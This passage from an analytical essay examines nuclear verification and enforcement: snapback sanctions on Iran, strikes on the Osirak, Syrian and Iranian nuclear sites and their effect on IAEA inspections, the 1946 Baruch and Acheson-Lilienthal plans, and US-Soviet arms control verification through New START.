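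The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, but nearly all the other Security Council members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear agreement. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, began the process of restoring them in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, according to Mishra (2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, an asset freeze, limits on missile work and a ban on all uranium enrichment, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails*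 (2025).

Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid and have since argued that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct enforcement. The Council has to agree on who chairs its committees, and in September 2026 the Iran committee still had no chair and could do nothing, according to The National. Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to report on violations, and their veto that month ended the panel's mandate before it had any members.

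Snapback thus let sanctions on Iran return without a veto, but a veto could still block the monitoring of those sanctions. It also made sanctions relief harder to promise, because the restored resolutions have no end date and lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The war makes it impossible to tell whether the restored sanctions alone would have persuaded Iran to cooperate with inspectors.

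### Monitoring without the Security Council

Russia had already ended independent UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that had reported on violations for 14 years. The panel included Russian and Chinese members. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep it, and China abstained. According to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), the North Korea panel confirmed several Russian violations in its last report and noted that Russia had stopped publishing its trade data in April 2022. Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, which would make Russia a customer of the country under sanctions.

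In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight of their partners set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. No outside government can shut the team down or veto its staff. But the team consists only of the United States and its allies and close partners, so Russia can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel that included a Russian expert.

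Iran may get a similar arrangement. *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (NDTV, 2026) mentions a team of France, Germany, Britain and the United States as one possibility, and *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Washington was pushing for a new multilateral body in October 2026. In November, the G7, a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, promised to keep applying the restored sanctions (*G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA*, Sputnik, 2026).

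If a veto ends monitoring, a coalition can replace it, because many governments have access to customs records, satellite pictures and bank data. It is much harder to make up for a large market that stays out of the sanctions. Anderson and colleagues point out that a sanctioning power must be strong relative to other great powers as well as to its target, because otherwise the target can turn to one of them for trade or protection. Between 2010 and 2013 Iran had no such alternative, because its largest customers, including China, reduced their purchases. By 2022 China was willing to buy from Iran, and US control over dollar payments was not enough on its own to stop it.

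Sanctions offer the clearest support so far for Choussat's claim, though the advantage is economic and helps with enforcement rather than verification. Sanctions fail without a market, currency or supplier that the target cannot replace, but no single state needs to control all of these. The United States controlled access to dollars, while Europe controlled SWIFT and its own oil purchases, and the pressure on Iran was greatest when they acted together.

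The dollar's strength also depends on the United States using it sparingly for sanctions. After several years of heavy American sanctions, the dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell to a 25-year low at the end of 2020, though it was still well over half. Russia, Venezuela and Turkey moved some of their reserves into gold. Governments that expect sanctions for reasons unrelated to any weapons programme have an incentive to build payment systems that Washington cannot close, and a state that wants a bomb could later use those systems too.

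## Military strikes on nuclear sites and what they did to verification

A government that doubts sanctions will work may decide to bomb the target's plants. Choussat's third example, the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, is one of the most direct uses of a military advantage against a nuclear programme. The bombs destroyed or badly damaged all three plants that Iran was known to be running. Since then, no inspector has seen the uranium those plants had produced.

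### What a strike requires

Even a dominant air force may not know where all its targets are. When an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study that the US Air Force commissioned. The coalition controlled the sky, but it took inspectors, who could enter buildings and demand documents, to find most of the programme.

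The attacker also needs bombs that can reach the target. Iran built its Fordow plant under roughly 80 metres of rock, too deep for any bomb Israel owned. The United States had a bomb weighing about 13.6 tonnes that might reach the plant, and it dropped twelve of them there.

Strikes can also provoke retaliation. Israel faced little after bombing Iraq in 1981, when Iraq was already at war with Iran, or Syria in 2007, when Syria chose not to respond. Iran answered the June 2025 attacks by firing hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel. In the war that began in February 2026, it has also attacked Gulf states that host American forces. Bahrain was still intercepting Iranian drones in mid-November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

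Some parts of a nuclear programme are easier to destroy than others. A reactor is large, expensive and hard to hide, and a country may need years and a foreign supplier to replace it. Centrifuges are small, and a country can make them in ordinary workshops. A few trucks can carry a country's whole stock of enriched uranium, and scientists keep their knowledge after a strike.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states bombed another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Allied forces attacked the heavy water plant in Norway that supplied German scientists, Iran and Israel each bombed the same Iraqi reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's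 programme but did not attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that an attack was more likely if the two states had already fought each other, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

On this evidence, the states that use force are mostly already in a dispute with the country they attack. A central authority meant to act for all states would be an unusual attacker. A country under inspection also has reason to ask which of its enemies will read the inspectors' reports.

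*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by the same two authors, found that strikes had delayed nuclear programmes, but that success had depended on a combination of conditions that might not recur. There have been few cases, and the record probably overstates how well strikes work because governments tend to attack where they expect to succeed.

### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft flew about 1,000 kilometres and destroyed it before it started up, so the strike did not spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

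Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs and that attacking it once it was running would have been far more dangerous to people nearby. Iraq had also bought a laboratory from Italy that could separate small amounts of plutonium. Supporters of the raid say it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later, and Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for having "made our job much easier".

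Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar of Iraq's nuclear history, came to a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraq had no proper weapons programme before the raid. Its scientists were exploring the possibility without a firm order or much money, the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been on site. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme, and the regime released a leading physicist from detention to run it. The raid forced Iraq to enrich uranium without foreign help, which was a slower route, but by her account Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later.

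The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, which nobody can observe. The raid either delayed him by years, if he had already decided to build a bomb, or led him to that decision. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about the state of the programme in 1981 makes the second reading more likely, though a ruler who later spent so heavily on a bomb might well have ordered one without the raid.

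The effect on verification is easier to judge. Iraq's best route to a bomb had run through a building that foreigners staffed and inspected, but after the raid it ran through workshops that inspectors did not know existed. Some of the highly enriched French reactor fuel had already reached Iraq and survived the raid, and inspectors checked it about twice a year. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to extract the uranium from its reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. The war of January 1991 stopped this diversion, which safeguards would probably have caught too late.

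### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, and it did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years. Its silence made it easier for Syria not to respond. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and within weeks it had cleared the wreckage and started a new building on the same site.

The United States did not tell the IAEA about the suspected reactor until the following April, seven months after the bombs had destroyed much of the evidence. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that governments with such information should have brought it to the inspectors first. Inspectors made one visit, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused a second visit and kept inspectors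 away from three other places that might have been connected with the site.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025, after the fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, the agency reported finding uranium particles at one of the three other places as well.

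The raid succeeded in destroying the reactor, and nobody has found any sign that Syria rebuilt it. Israel had the intelligence it needed and did not wait for an international finding. Inspectors could have determined for everyone else whether the site was a reactor with a few visits in 2007. Instead, it took almost four years to get an answer, which was still only a probable one.

### What inspectors knew in Iran

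Iran differed from both earlier cases because inspectors were already inside the plants. They had measured most of the material that worried other governments. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Iran also had 184 kg enriched to 20%, about six tonnes to 5% and 2.4 tonnes to 2%.

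The 60% stock contained about 265 kg of U-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kg (one significant quantity) each if Iran enriched it further.

Their knowledge had gaps even then, and these matter in deciding how much of the later ignorance the strikes caused.

| Subject | Before 13 June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 98% of the stock verified | Amount and location unknown |
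| The three working enrichment plants | Under inspection | No access since the strikes |
| A fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, first visit due the next day | Exact location unknown, never visited |
| Workshops that make centrifuges | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Past undeclared work at four places | Under investigation, with little Iranian help | Unresolved |

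Iran itself had caused the gaps in the last two rows by dropping the Additional Protocol and failing for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. But the agency had not found a bomb programme. Its May 2025 assessment gave clear evidence of safeguards violations but none of a current illicit programme, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted at the time.

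### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. On the same day Iran told the agency about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked the next morning, and the agency cancelled the visit and stopped work. On 22 June the United States bombed three sites. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

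The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group led by the nuclear expert David Albright, counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges destroyed or out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The group saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the three plants. Iranian officials have said the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium.

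The uranium stockpile seems to have suffered less damage. Iran had stored much of its most highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the attacks hit tunnel entrances and surface buildings. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western governments believe the bulk of the 60% uranium is intact. According to Reuters, the agency estimates that one site holds more than 200 kg. The agency cannot confirm these estimates without a visit.

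Inspections restarted for a while. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power reactor at the end of August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume work at all declared sites. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities. But Iran never let them into the bombed ones, and it never filed the report on their condition that its safeguards agreement requires. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

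By 27 February 2026, IAEA inspectors had visited every undamaged facility in Iran at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Some later news reports missed this, including the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which names Bushehr as the only facility inspected since the previous June. That is true only of the period since the second war began.

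Meanwhile the agency watched the other sites by satellite. It saw vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not tell what any of it was for. It wrote to Iran on 6 February asking to visit the tunnels and the new enrichment plant. Iran replied that both had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were untenable.

### The war of 2026

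American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. Technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The agency stopped its work in Iran for the second time.

Accounts differ on whether this war has hit nuclear sites. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* describes no "major strikes" on them since June 2025, while Hürriyet Daily News reports that nuclear facilities have been hit. The IAEA's report of 4 June settles most of it. It records attacks on the sites of some nuclear facilities and lists the damage it knew of:

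- At Natanz, satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant by 3 March. Iran reported attacks on the site on 12 and 21 March, and the agency later saw damage to other buildings there that had no nuclear purpose.
- At Bushehr, Iran reported attacks on four dates between 4 March and 27 April. The agency saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.
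- At Khondab, an attack on 27 March severely damaged a plant that makes heavy water. Such a plant handles no nuclear material, so the agency does not class it as a nuclear facility.

Nuclear sites were therefore targets again, but nothing on the agency's list compares with the destruction of June 2025, so "no major strikes" is a fair description, at least up to early June. Fighting near reactors is still dangerous. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station then needed diesel generators for backup.

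In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). That week Iran said it would not open the bombed sites. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said no one could inspect them until Iran and the agency had agreed on a protocol for wartime visits, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By November the talks had stalled, and American aircraft were still attacking Iranian missile sites.

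### Referral and the November meeting

The IAEA's statute required the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council after its June 2025 finding, but the Board put this off for more than a year to give Iran time to change course. On 10 June 2026 it passed a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, telling Iran to declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it (IAEA). Iran did neither, and the Board referred it to the Council on 9 September. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

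The formal grounds for the referral were old uranium traces at undeclared sites, although Iran's refusal to allow access to the bombed plants dominated the debate. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility", given the Russian and Chinese vetoes (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

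Little had changed when the Board met again in the third week of November. In the previous quarter, inspectors had worked only at Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The agency had missed about seventeen monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had been without continuity of knowledge for a year and a half.

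### Two accounts of the refusal

The four Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They argue, mainly on legal grounds, that a safeguards agreement binds the state that signed it and that no state may suspend one by itself. They accept that the fighting has affected inspectors' work, but say the agency knows of no technical or safety reason that now keeps its staff out, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They also argue that the system would not survive if a state could pause its obligations whenever it felt threatened.

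Iran says it remains committed to safeguards and will return to them once conditions allow. It told the agency in November that discussions could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. Russia and China joined it in a statement to the Board. The three countries want the attacks to end and the threats withdrawn, with credible guarantees against new ones, before inspections fully resume. Iran also complains that it has no assurance that attackers will not use what inspectors learn (Israel National News). Its officials accuse Grossi of passing information to the United States and Israel.

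There is no public proof of that accusation. The attackers hardly needed a leak, because the agency's quarterly reports, which the Board usually makes public, had long shown where Iran enriched uranium and how many centrifuges it used.

The location of the uranium that survived may still be secret. In its November 2025 resolution, the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including "the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". Those reports go to the Security Council and to the Board, on which the United States sits. An inspector who did the job properly would therefore be telling one of the attackers where a possible target is. This is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off, and the events of February 2026 strengthened Iran's security argument. On 3 February Grossi wrote that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the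 removal of "perceived threats", and the bombing began 25 days later.

Some of Iran's conduct doesn't fit this explanation. It closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors more than four years before anyone bombed its enrichment plants. The agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, which would have spared inspectors a visit to a target, but Iran has not taken up the offer. Eslami's latest condition, set on 29 November, is that the agency must first condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). A condemnation might restore some trust in the agency, but it would not protect nuclear sites from bombing.

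Both accounts are probably partly right. Iran has a sound military reason to hide the stockpile, and a long record of hiding things without such a reason. An outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Iran is protecting the uranium or using it. Sending the uranium abroad would remove both the target and the suspicion. Washington has demanded this, but Iran had resisted giving it up by the time the second war began.

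### Destroyed plants and missing uranium

The strikes achieved a great deal if the aim was to stop Iran's industrial enrichment. They achieved much less if the aim was to keep Iran away from a bomb, because Iran had already done most of the necessary enrichment before June 2025. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The work needed to turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste is

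P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

where p, t and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, waste and feed. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Making it from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 5,400 units. Making it from 49 kg of uranium at 60%, with waste at 20%, takes about 62.

If an advanced Iranian centrifuge does five separative work units a year, a common estimate, then 170 of them could do the second job in about four weeks. That is fewer than 1% of the centrifuges the strikes knocked out. Iran would also need a working hall to put them in and a way to turn the enriched uranium into metal, and the bombing damaged its facilities for making metal too. But 170 centrifuges would fit in a small underground room, and inspectors have had no count of Iran's centrifuges since 2021.

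A defender of Choussat's claim could answer that a power with control of the airspace does not need to know where every kilogram of uranium is, as long as it can see a new plant being built and destroy it. On this view, the strategic advantage replaces verification. The defender could point out that Iran has not openly rebuilt an enrichment plant in the 17 months since the first strikes.

That answer relies on intelligence at least as much as on aircraft, and small, deep sites would test it. Five months after the June 2025 strikes, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, still listed two sites to watch that had not been attacked, including one under Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz. American intelligence agencies may know much more than the IAEA does, but in the autumn of 2026 Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on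 Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that it does not know everything it wants to.

The strikes may also have changed what Iran wants, as Braut-Hegghammer thinks the Osirak raid changed what Iraq wanted. In November, Iran's Assembly of Experts called for the country to review its defence doctrine and consider leaving the NPT. The New York Times had reported earlier that month that a growing number of clerics and officials wanted to drop the commitment not to build nuclear weapons, according to The Insider's *AP*. If Iran's leaders agree with them, they will already have a stockpile that inspectors could once measure to the kilogram but no longer can.

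## American and Soviet verification before and after nuclear parity

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an air strike, and neither did the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. By the early 1970s the two countries had reached parity, a rough balance in which neither could disarm the other and escape retaliation. They tried to limit nuclear weapons both during the American monopoly and under parity.

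During the American nuclear monopoly, the United States and the Soviet Union reached no arms control agreements, and Washington could not tell how far Soviet scientists had got. Under parity the two countries signed a series of treaties, and in most years from 1988 to 2020 inspectors from each country visited the other's missile sites. This history conflicts with the broad reading of Choussat's claim, which implies that verification should have been easier during the monopoly.

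### A plan to spread the dangerous plants

In early 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to propose a policy on international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants did most of the work. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March.

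The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, with international inspectors to check compliance, and concluded that this offered "no promise of adequate security". The same plants could serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of national operators who knew the plants better than the inspectors did.

The consultants proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would control uranium mining, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence, with light inspection. The Authority would be part of the United Nations, recruit staff from many countries and keep reviewing which activities counted as dangerous.

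International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine or enrich uranium, any national mine or enrichment plant is a breach, whatever its purpose. The NPT later let its members own enrichment plants, so an Iranian plant did not in itself prove a breach.

The Authority would also place its plants and stockpiles so as to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the world's capacity and one government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once. The other four countries could take over the plants on their own soil and together have four times as much capacity. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described seizure as a clear signal of warlike intent that would leave other nations able to respond, alone or together. The plan aimed to prevent a surprise attack, and did not claim to make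 atomic war impossible.

This plan would have created a central authority without a dominant state behind it. The Authority would have had no army, and no member would have held more than its share of the plants. Its security depended on how the other members responded if one seized its share, which the plan left open. The country seizing its plants would choose the moment and could have its bomb workshops ready. It might invade a neighbour for more plants, and a large industrial state could turn its share into bombs faster than a small one could. Giving one member all the plants would solve none of these problems, since the others would then have no defence against that member.

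The consultants proposed that the United States give up its monopoly in stages. They thought it would disappear anyway within five to twenty years, and that international control would only speed this up. The Authority would start by surveying and controlling raw materials. The American plants, bombs and weapons laboratory would come under international control later, on a timetable that governments still had to negotiate. If the plan broke down partway, the plants would still be in the United States.

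The consultants presented this timetable to reassure Americans. A Soviet reader could see it as a demand that the Soviet Union open its uranium deposits to foreign geologists while the United States kept its bombs for some years.

### Whose bombs would go first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority the consultants had proposed and added penalties, which they had left out. Punishment for breaking the rules would be swift and certain, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a violator. Control would be introduced in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system, including the penalties, was working.

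Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that kept the veto and reversed the order of steps. States would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Since only the United States had any, it alone would have disarmed.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and gone without the bomb while the United States kept its own. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The veto mattered because the United States could usually count on most votes in the Council. Without the veto, an American-led majority backed by the world's only atomic arsenal could have punished the Soviet Union. Baruch's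 plan is probably the closest any government has come to proposing the kind of authority Choussat describes.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises documents from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested adding permanent control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved this two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

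Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's account, he and Molotov were careful about their public position, but this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up his.

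In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Talks continued without progress. A draft directive for Soviet delegates in November 1948 still described quotas for atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

The American atomic monopoly gave Stalin a strong reason to want a bomb. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought Washington should threaten war if Moscow refused international control of atomic energy, but the United States did not use its monopoly to force Stalin to stop his bomb program. The case therefore shows only what an atomic monopoly achieved without an ultimatum.

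An ultimatum probably would not have worked. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was the largest in Europe. In May 1949 the Harmon report, an American military study, concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

### The test that nobody in Washington foresaw

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, three and a half years after the consultants guessed that the American monopoly would last at least five more years. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely.

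By then the evidence had reached American laboratories. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive particles on a paper filter. Chemists identified them as debris from a recent atomic explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The US Air Force had begun regular sampling flights only shortly before the detection.

The American nuclear monopoly was a military and technological advantage, but it gave the United States almost no intelligence advantage. American officials could not visit Soviet plants and had few sources inside the country. The Soviet Union, the weaker side, had several spies in the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on details of the bomb's design. Air sampling revealed the first Soviet test only after it had happened, and it could not find the reactor or the factories. It also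 did not require superiority, since any country downwind with suitable aircraft and laboratories could have done it.

### Counting missiles from orbit

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet leadership rejected the proposal as licensed spying. American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union anyway, from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in 1960. That August an American satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites within two years. Neither side had to ask permission to use satellites, and each came to accept that the other's would pass overhead.

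Arms control negotiators then wrote treaties around what was hard to hide from satellite cameras, such as missile silos, submarines under construction and large radars. In May 1972 the two countries signed the first strategic arms agreements, SALT I. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles. The United States could have 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union 1,618 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site.

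Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would check the other by national technical means, meaning its own satellites, radars and other sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide anything from it. A standing commission would hear complaints. In terms of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, these promises exposed very little, because each military could already see the other's bases.

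But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, so the Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew within the agreed limits.

The United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals after parity. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims that governments have pursued through arms control treaties: reducing weapons in general, removing weapons that reward a surprise attack, and keeping an advantage over a dangerous rival. It argues that the ABM Treaty appealed to American supporters of all three. A government could want a military edge and still accept a treaty that each side could check.

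Each side accused the other of breaches. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos kept its satellites from seeing the silos, and the United States reduced the size of the shelters. The most serious American complaint concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites photographed in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

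The United States could not make the Soviet Union demolish the radar by force, but it refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty, which Moscow wanted, while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. This took six years and a new Soviet leadership, but the Soviet Union corrected the violation even though it was as strong as the United States. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.

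### Inspectors at missile bases

Satellites alone could not verify the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, because many of these missiles travelled on trucks and could be hidden in sheds. The complete ban helped inspectors, as international ownership would have in 1946, because a single missile anywhere was a violation and they did not have to check the number of missiles against a limit.

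The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, then watched the missiles being crushed, burned or blown up. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to listed sites over thirteen years, with the yearly limit falling from 20 to 15 and then to 10. Throughout those years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and checked what came out of its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

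The United States had long demanded inspections anywhere in Soviet territory at any time, expecting the Soviets to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted in 1987, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers realised that Soviet officers would get the same rights in the United States. Washington settled for inspections of listed sites because, like Britain in the 1920s, it had secrets that it didn't want an equally strong rival to see.

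The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, cut each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. By the time it expired in 2009, American teams had carried out more than 600 inspections and Russian teams more than 400. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, which gave an upper limit and not necessarily the actual number.

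New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads themselves. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and both made all 18 in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about moving, converting or destroying weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that this system was less demanding than START I's.

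The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how a warhead inspection worked. When inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts had to declare the number of warheads on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked how many it actually carried. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false number risked being discovered. Each side could conduct ten of these inspections a year.

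The IAEA's calculation for containers gives a rough idea of how well this worked. Suppose a country has 450 deployed missiles and inspectors choose ten at random in a year. If the country secretly adds 100 warheads, one on each of 100 missiles, the inspectors have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false declaration. If it instead adds four to each of 25 missiles, the chance falls to about 44%. The real chance was lower, since inspectors could not reach missiles on submarines at sea. But a government that repeated the second method for several years would probably be caught.

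### Suspension and expiry

The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014, thirteen years after inspections under it had ended. American intelligence had found that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington raised the matter for years and imposed sanctions on Russian companies involved, but Russia deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed both countries to build such missiles. Iklé had warned about this kind of weak penalty, which leaves a country caught cheating no worse off.

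New START failed differently, because inspections stopped before anyone had found a serious breach of its limits. Both sides suspended visits in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia refused.

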